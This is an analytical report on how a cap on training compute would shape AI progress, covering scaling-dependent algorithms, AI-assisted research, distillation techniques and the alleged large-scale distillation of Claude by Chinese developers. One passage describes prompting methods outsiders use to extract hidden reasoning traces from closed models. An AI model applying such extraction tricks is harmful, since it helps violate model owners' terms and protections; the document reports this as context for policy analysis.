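They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. At an easy loss target, it needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. At a harder one, it needed 29 times less. The reason lies in the scaling law for each network, which in simplified form is

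loss − floor = a ÷ Cᵅ

where C is training compute, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. If two methods have the same α, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. If the newer method has a higher α, its advantage keeps growing. With an α of 0.10 for the new method and 0.08 for the old, for example, every 10,000-fold increase in the new method's compute makes its advantage ten times as large.

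Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and training text was worth another 3.7. Everything else they count comes to 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360x since 2012, and the first two factors account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20x. (The figures have changed between versions. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930x.)

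The researchers infer that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if training runs stopped growing. Developers would no longer get the larger gains that existing methods bring as runs grow. They could also miss new methods that look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries them in a large enough run.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the slowdown in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Using the first edition's figures for 2017 to 2025, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at that constant scale came from the Transformer, without which the doubling time would have been much longer.

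It is uncertain how much of this carries over to today's models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline result extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling, since researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. They did not test post-training or better data, and Ho considers better data the main source of recent progress.

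Forethought suspects that post-training depends on scale too. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can only reinforce successes, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally learns little. There is also evidence that the mixture-of-experts design saves more compute in larger runs, although Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a fixed 2x. One study puts the gain at 7x at 10²² FLOP and another at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, but both find that it grows with the size of the run. Filtering the training data may instead help small runs most.

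Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted methods into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They added several methods to nanoGPT, a simple public version of GPT-2, at two sizes. They measured the gain as the number of training steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

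| Change to the model | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The first two changes keep the network's internal values stable and encode the order of the tokens. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, without changing its result. The last two simplify attention to reduce the computation it needs. They made the smaller model worse and left the larger one's performance roughly unchanged.

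Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue even if everyone's compute were frozen, and they often cite the combined gain of about 3.5x. But that gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size, even though the methods are supposed to help equally at any scale. The figures for sparse attention are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, so its gain should be at least 1 by the researchers' own definition. The experiment tested only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it shows that some methods help small models but provides little evidence about runs near a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

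### How much progress a cap would leave

These findings are largely compatible, because a method can take little compute to develop and still give its largest gains at large scale. The Transformer is the clearest example. Its inventors needed only eight chips, yet its estimated advantage over the LSTM is more than 40 times as large at 10²² FLOP as at 10¹⁵. A cap would therefore leave most research legal but reduce what developers can gain from some of the results.

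Part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop as soon as a cap kept developers' training runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues show that if a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't rise at all, because they assume that gain is fixed at 2x.

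New methods could still raise efficiency under a cap, and they would be easier to test in one respect. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI. A company planning a run bigger than any before therefore has to guess from smaller experiments how a method will behave. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would only need to know how the method behaves at that scale. A leader that used to train at 10²⁶ FLOP could run ten full-sized tests with the compute it used for one of its former runs, but a laggard with barely enough chips for one run at the cap would still have to guess.

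The model in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, helps to separate the effects of a cap from those of a limit on chips. It assumes that algorithms improve through experiments and that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits how many experiments a company can run:

yearly growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × yearly growth of E

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation holds once growth reaches a steady rate. If a limit on chips stopped E from growing, efficiency would keep improving for a time, but more and more slowly. A cap on run size doesn't stop E from growing, so algorithmic progress could continue at its old rate, and only the contribution from larger training runs would be lost.

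Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year. If training compute would otherwise grow 5x a year, algorithms contribute about 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, so a capped leader would continue at roughly 44% of its former pace. This is close to the earlier estimate of a little over half. But the model assumes that every efficiency gain is independent of scale, so it probably overstates the pace a capped leader would keep. It also assumes that extra research labour, human or artificial, makes no difference.

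A cap's effect on the laggard depends on how much its catch-up relies on growing runs. If efficiency took twice as long to double under a cap, every catch-up time in the last table would double too. A laggard that had been gaining efficiency at 6x a year would need 31 months instead of 15 to close a tenfold gap in compute. But a slowdown that large seems more likely for the leader than for the laggard. Scher's catch-up rates come from models that reach a fixed capability with less and less compute, so growing runs can't inflate them the way they inflate estimates of frontier progress. A laggard can also enlarge its runs until it reaches the cap.

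Whether algorithmic progress continues under a cap affects how long the cap would remain effective. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that regulators would have to lower a training threshold whenever better algorithms brought dangerous models below it. If progress went on long enough, small, unmonitored clusters of chips could train such models. Some proposals would therefore restrict algorithmic research as well as large runs. Forethought argues that the case for such restrictions is weaker if most gains depend on scale, because a fixed cap would then hold for longer. But it adds that there may be more methods that become useful only at today's scales than researchers found at smaller ones, in which case past progress is a poor guide.

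### Whether scarcity makes laggards more inventive

A developer that is behind can overtake the leader only by finding better methods of its own, since copying brings it at most to the leader's level. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Ho, examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can do this. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

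A lagging company that can't afford a large training run has more to gain by risking an untested method that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several such methods. A leader planning a large run has reason to stay with a recipe it trusts, because a failure would be very expensive.

Even so, Ho expects the leaders to innovate faster. They can test more ideas, and they benefit most from methods that work best at scale. They can also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

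That record is less conclusive than it looks. Ho concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute for these ideas, and Barnett's figures support him for the Transformer. Seven of the 36 innovations Barnett examined came from universities, which have far fewer chips than any leading company. One of the seven is FlashAttention, which nearly every developer of large language models has adopted in some form. If talent explains the leaders' record better than compute does, neither a cap nor a limit on chips would remove that advantage.

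A cap would change these incentives. Suppose a new method makes training 3x as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP and 6x as efficient at 10²⁶. Without a cap, a leader that trains at 10²⁶ gains twice as much from it as a laggard that trains at 10²⁵, and the leader's tenfold lead in effective compute grows to twentyfold. If a cap limits both to 10²⁵, each gains 3x. The leader would also lose its reason for caution, because a failed run at the cap would use a much smaller part of its budget. Laggards would then face a rival that is as willing to take risks as they are and has more chips for experiments.

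### How findings reach the other side

If each side kept its discoveries to itself, the leader's larger budget for experiments should have given it much better methods by now. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a developer's efficiency is proportional to its compute for experiments, E, raised to the power λ ÷ β, provided its experiments grow at a steady rate. If that power were a half, a developer with 16 times the compute for experiments would have methods four times as efficient, in addition to its larger training runs. A lead of only half a year is hard to reconcile with such an advantage. Either extra experiments improve efficiency less than the model assumes or, more plausibly, many of the leader's findings reach the developers that are behind.

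Published papers are the most visible way that innovations spread between developers. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett identifies in DeepSeek-V3. He cautions that developers tend to cite their own work, so five may be an overestimate. Of the 36 innovations on his full list, 24 came wholly or partly from the United States and six from China.

Findings also spread when researchers change employers or talk to friends at other companies, and rivals can sometimes learn enough from a product's existence to build their own. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold, knowing AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold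 2's 90%, and used roughly half as much training compute.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to o1. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. Part of other companies' delay may therefore have come from a lack of experience or chips rather than the difficulty of the idea.

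Copying takes time even when the method is fully known, because the developer has to train a new model. Ho assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. He also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy whatever worked. Studies of other industries suggest that firms benefit from their rivals' knowledge, but only to a limited extent. In one, a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3%. That figure can't be converted into compute, but it doesn't suggest that copying would make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

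The leaders also copy from others. Their researchers read academic papers and can inspect any open-weight model, and staff move to the better-funded companies as well as away from them. Published research now favours the leaders, because DeepSeek describes its methods in detail while OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about theirs. The leaders would lose some of this benefit if Chinese developers became more secretive, and Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

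During a freeze, the three-month delay would matter less. If the leader can't train a larger model while the laggard is reproducing an old result, the time spent copying makes the laggard catch up later but doesn't put it further behind. The leader's stock of unpublished findings would matter more, because the laggard would be trying to reconstruct them. The leader could protect these findings by publishing less and giving staff more reason to stay. It could also withhold new products so that competitors wouldn't learn what was possible, but this would cost it revenue. None of these measures would affect what other companies had already learned.

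### Research done by AI systems

The leader has another advantage if AI systems can do part of the research, because it has the best models and the most chips to run them on. A training-only freeze doesn't restrict running models, so the leader could switch chips it had reserved for a large training run to running research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps.

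The companies' own figures suggest that such agents already do a good deal of the work. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a report on the use of AI in its own laboratories, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday, though people still decide what needs doing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

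Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, though both articles report on the same Anthropic paper. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. According to both articles, Anthropic's staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

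This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If p is the share of a project that AI can speed up and s is the factor by which it does so, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Making the coding instantaneous would raise this to only about 1.7, because the rest of the time is spent choosing questions, reviewing results and waiting for experiments to finish.

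There is outside evidence of a speed-up, but it is narrow. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. The share of working days on which a contributor completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This finding doesn't rely on OpenAI's own ratings, but it covers engineering on only one product, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better training methods.

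AI assistance widens the gap only if it speeds up the leaders' research more than the laggards'. Laggards can use AI agents too, including their own open models and whatever access they have to the leaders' products, but their best models are about half a year behind and they have fewer chips to run them on. Suppose better methods would raise efficiency 3x a year on both sides without AI assistance, and that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast for the leader and 1.2 times as fast for the laggard. The leader's methods then improve 5.2x a year and the laggard's 3.7x. After a year the leader has gained a further factor of 1.4, if the laggard copies none of it. That is small compared with a tenfold difference in compute, but it would compound, and the leader's better methods could also produce better research agents.

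In April 2026, Ho judged the existing gains perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Researchers disagree about how far these gains could go without larger training runs. If experiments are the main constraint, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, extra agents would soon compete with those experiments for the same chips. Epoch AI's earlier essay on software progress suggests that better data may be less subject to this limit. For example, agents could write and check practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which would improve models without enlarging the largest run. A leader would benefit most from that if the freeze left post-training uncapped.

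## How distillation moves capability from a leading model to a weaker one

A trailing developer can also make progress by using the leader's finished models. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Leaders do this too. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. But a leader has no stronger teacher for its best model, so distillation favours developers that are behind. How much capability it transfers depends on the student and on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see.

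### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. They wanted to compress large image and speech recognition models into small ones that Google could afford to run for many users. A network that recognises handwritten digits gives each digit a raw score z, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

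probability of digit i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all digits j

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the teacher is given an image of a 2 and outputs logits of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7" (ignoring the other digits). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, which is hardly more informative than the label "2". At a temperature of 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%, which makes it easy to see that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The label doesn't reveal that.

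The student trains on both the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − w) × H(label, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target distribution and q is the student's. The first term uses the raised temperature for both models, and the second uses a temperature of 1. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first term, so the factor T² keeps the two in balance. Hinton and his co-authors got their best results with much less weight on the label.

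If the student's logits for the same image are 5, 3 and 3, its probabilities at a temperature of 5 are 43%, 29% and 29%. Its cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.98, which would fall to a minimum of 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training changes each logit in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities, so it raises the logit for "2" and lowers the other two, with "7" falling about twice as much as "3". Training on the label alone would lower "3" and "7" equally.

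On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the teacher. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

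### Learning from text alone

A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a developer with access to those probabilities can apply the same loss at each position in a text. Developers distilling their own models can use the probabilities and even the network's internal activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders who distil a closed model against its owner's wishes often get only the text it writes.

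Text is enough for a simpler procedure, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its first major reasoning model. DeepSeek collected prompts, mostly mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. It had the teacher answer each one several times and recorded both the answer and the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. It then discarded wrong answers, as well as traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Finally, it fine-tuned the student to predict each token of the remaining text from the tokens before it. The loss is the one used in pre-training:

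loss = −Σ ln (student's probability of the next token in the teacher's text)

This works because the teacher's text reflects its probabilities. If the teacher writes "so" 70% of the time at some point in an argument and "therefore" 30%, a large collection of its texts will contain the two words in about those proportions, and a student trained on them will learn the same split. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for counting such fine-tuning as distillation. However, each text shows only one choice at each position, so the student needs more examples than it would with the full probabilities.

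Reasoning traces are especially valuable because the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. Companies that sell reasoning models therefore usually hide the full traces. According to Frontier Model Forum, outsiders try to recover them by writing prompts that demand step-by-step reasoning, or by asking the model to correct or grade someone else's reasoning.

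### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When it writes its own answer, an early error can lead to situations that the training examples never covered. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

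In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The usual score, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines it, is

reward = ln (teacher's probability of the token) − ln (student's probability of the token)

Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If the student writes the first, the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or +0.59. If it writes the second, the reward is −1.61. Training makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, until the student's probabilities match the teacher's and both rewards are zero. The average reward at the start is −0.51, which is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

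On-policy distillation scores every token of a model's answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score to an answer thousands of tokens long. Scoring every token saves a lot of compute. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Alibaba's on-policy recipe for Qwen3 at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. The developers of the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use the method in post-training.

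On-policy distillation requires closer access to the teacher, because the teacher has to evaluate text the student wrote and return probabilities for it. At minimum, the method needs one probability per position, for the token the student chose. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the teacher's probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens, and the full version uses them for the whole vocabulary. The standard method also assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens, though *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends it to models that don't.

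A laggard can meet these requirements with its own larger models or with any open-weight model, but usually not with the leaders' closed models. It could ask a closed model for written criticism of its student's attempts, but this is less precise than a score for every token, and the laggard would have to pay for it on each attempt. On-policy distillation is therefore better suited to passing capability down within a company, or between open models, than to catching up with a closed leader.

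### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek's experiments show how much capability text alone can transfer. The company fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems answered by an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came largely from the company's earlier work on DeepSeek-V3.

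The table compares the four Qwen students with the finished R1. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
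|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active parameters, 671 billion in total) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student gets about 90% of R1's score on three of the tests and 97% on MATH-500. Below 14 billion parameters, scores on the harder tests fall quickly. The smallest student gets 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36% of R1's score on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. Size isn't the only factor, because a 70-billion-parameter student based on Llama did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one based on Qwen, and about as well on LiveCodeBench.

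DeepSeek also tested whether the same 32-billion-parameter base model could learn to reason as well without a teacher. The model went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts at each step, or over five million attempts in all. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the distilled student.

Epoch AI's essay on lagging developers says these students trained on R1's token probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports only fine-tuning on the examples. A lagging developer could have done that fine-tuning as a customer if it had access to the model's answers and full reasoning traces.

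### The compute cost of distillation

The data set averages 5,355 tokens per example, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. By the formula for training compute, one pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the run took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single machine with eight of the chips assumed in the earlier examples could finish it in about a week, and the 10,000-chip data centre could do that much computation in under ten minutes. Training R1 itself took about 2,000 times as much compute, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 250,000 times as much.

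A run-size cap would therefore not restrict this kind of fine-tuning. The run would use 0.02% of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. Even training a student with 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of teacher text would take only 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. If the rule counted pre-training and post-training compute together, distillation would barely change the total. To limit distillation, a government or the leader would have to restrict access to the teacher's outputs.

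The figure leaves out most of the compute used to train the student. Pre-training a model of this size on 10 trillion tokens, for example, would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. DeepSeek could skip pre-training because Alibaba had already published the base model. A laggard that wants to match a frontier model needs a strong base model of its own, and the cap does apply to the run that pre-trains it.

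It also leaves out the compute the teacher uses to generate the training data. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so 4.3 billion tokens from a model of R1's size take 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If DeepSeek kept one answer in four, the teacher would have used about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, not far below the compute used for fine-tuning. DeepSeek says creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours and cost $10,000. A customer would instead pay the teacher's owner. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the retained answers would cost $43,000, and the discarded ones would cost extra.

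### Limits of size and breadth

A student far smaller than its teacher can't match it in every ability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities. This limit matters most to a developer trying to catch up if the cap, or a lack of chips, keeps its base models much smaller than the leader's.

The savings from distillation also vary by task. Ho finds that it saved DeepSeek's students several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH-500, but only a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. Mathematics and programming make up 75% of the examples in DeepSeek's data set, and the paper reports the students' results only on mathematics, science and programming. A few billion tokens can teach a model how to work through problems, but they can't replace the facts it picks up from trillions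 of tokens in pre-training. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled, fit this pattern. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strong teacher's reasoning may be too long or too complex for a small student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with several teachers. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave higher rewards to the student's wrong answers than to its right ones, and the student's accuracy fell early in training. A teacher the same size as the student, improved by reinforcement learning, eventually gave the best result. These are very small models, and the problem may be milder for a laggard that is only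 half a year behind and trains large models itself.

On-policy distillation may add less new ability than the scores suggest. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students' accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems they could solve at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised every student's single-attempt accuracy, but never above the share it could solve in many attempts before training. That share changed little, by at most about 13 percentage points. Most of the gain came from problems the students could already solve occasionally. If this holds for larger models, a laggard would need another source for abilities its model completely lacks, such as a better base model or text generated by the teacher.

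### How much reinforcement learning the student still needs

The leading American companies say that Chinese developers distil their models on a large scale, so Chinese progress might stall if they lost access. But Chinese developers may use distilled text mainly to get reinforcement learning started. The largest gains may come later, when the model trains on its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers, without directly using other companies' outputs.

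Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on, and examples from a stronger model make those more likely. But a developer could instead let its own model try each problem many times and fine-tune it on the few correct answers, which takes more compute but doesn't require a stronger model. Or it could pay experts to write out solutions, as American companies do. Distillation is attractive largely because it is cheaper. The main bottleneck in reinforcement learning is usually a shortage of varied practice tasks and reliable automatic checks, which a stronger model's answers don't provide.

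DeepSeek's results support much of this argument. It trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, from the base model using reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning traces as examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the later stages of training largely fixed. In case the base model had already seen such traces, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba released before OpenAI announced o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

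In the 32-billion-parameter comparison, by contrast, the model trained without a teacher was still far behind the distilled student after five million attempts. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters also produced no meaningful gains on AIME. The most likely explanation is that large base models can discover good reasoning by trial and error, while smaller ones succeed too rarely and benefit much more from examples. A lagging developer with a base model as large as DeepSeek's would probably still progress without a teacher, but more slowly. Ho argues that even a developer with plenty of distilled text needs large-scale reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of task.

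### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Some researchers describe the teacher's performance as an upper limit on the student's. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, notes that distillation limits how well the student can perform. For pure imitation, this follows from the loss, which is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A student that did so would make the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does.

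Filtering a teacher's outputs can allow the student to outperform the teacher. If the teacher solves a type of problem in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the student trains only on successes and may succeed more than 60% of the time. Filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves, because it leaves no examples of those.

*DeepSeek-R1* allows a rough test, because DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to build R1 itself. It fine-tuned its original base model on them, so student and teacher were the same size. The teacher, the intermediate version of R1, scored 30.4% on hard LiveCodeBench problems and 81.8% on medium ones. The student scored 33.2% and 81.4%, and a further round of reinforcement learning raised its scores to 34.4% and 83.5%. The student roughly matched its teacher before the extra reinforcement learning and was ahead afterwards.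 The margins are small, and the examples that didn't come from the teacher may have contributed.

In a more recent experiment with on-policy distillation, a student outperformed its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six benchmarks, while its teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 73.8%. With the ordinary method, the student scored below the teacher. However, the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the student did more computation per token. The paper lists four benchmarks on which the student was ahead, all of them mathematics competitions.

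A developer that distils first and then trains further can get past the ceiling on imitation. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score a long way without a teacher, and nothing in the method limits a model to another model's level. Above the teacher's level, though, the lagging developer no longer saves anything by copying, and it needs the same practice tasks, checks and compute as any other developer would.

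### When the teacher stops improving

Before a freeze, a laggard distils from a moving target, since the leader keeps improving while the laggard trains. As a simple model, suppose each round of distillation closes half of the gap that existed when the round began, while the leader gains a fixed number of points:

new gap = old gap ÷ 2 + leader's gain during the round

If each round of distillation halves the gap and the leader gains 4 points per round on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of 8 points stays at 8, because 8 ÷ 2 + 4 = 8. If a freeze then stops the leader completely, the gap falls to 4 after one round, 2 after the second and 1 after the third. With rounds of three or four months, the laggard would be within a point of the leader in about a year. The halving is only an assumption, and later rounds would probably achieve less, because the abilities that are easiest to copy would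 be copied first. But the same amount of copying that only kept the gap steady before the freeze could nearly close it afterwards.

A fixed teacher also lets the laggard reuse the teacher's answers. DeepSeek trained six student models on one set of examples, and a laggard that later builds a larger base model can fine-tune it on answers already recorded. The laggard can still use those answers if the leader cuts off access during the freeze.

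A student model has less to copy as it approaches its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the rewards shrink to zero as the two models' probabilities converge. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a higher-scoring model is a useful teacher only if it also offers the student something new. A lagging developer whose model had already absorbed what an old frontier model could offer would therefore gain little from more of its answers. The developer also wouldn't know how the leader had trained the frontier model. Toner notes that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's training process but can't fully reproduce the teacher.

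In practice, the leader could still improve its old model through tuning and longer reasoning. Each improved model it released would give the laggard new outputs to copy, including answers that had taken the leader a lot of inference compute to produce. The leader could prevent this only by keeping the improved models to itself.

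## How much distillation has narrowed the gap in practice

American companies say Chinese developers distil American models on an industrial scale, and the companies' records of suspicious traffic make this fairly credible. The benefit to the Chinese developers is much harder to establish. Published estimates suggest that, without distillation, Chinese models would trail American ones by roughly three to seven more months. Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil in autumn 2026, which gives a first, imperfect test of those estimates.

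### The scale that American companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests software over many steps.

By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges, more than ten times the earlier count, to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Most of the traffic came from Alibaba, which accounted for more than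 151 million messages in three months, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk adds that Alibaba targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

These volumes are large compared with what DeepSeek used to train its student models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. Ho and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both think this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If Alibaba's exchanges were the same length, it would have collected about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than 250 times as many as in DeepSeek's data set. Training a model with 22 billion active parameters on all of those tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% of a cap of 10²⁵. At $10 per million tokens, the text would cost about $12 million. Much of it may be repetitive, though,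 and Anthropic can see who sends requests but not what they do with the answers.

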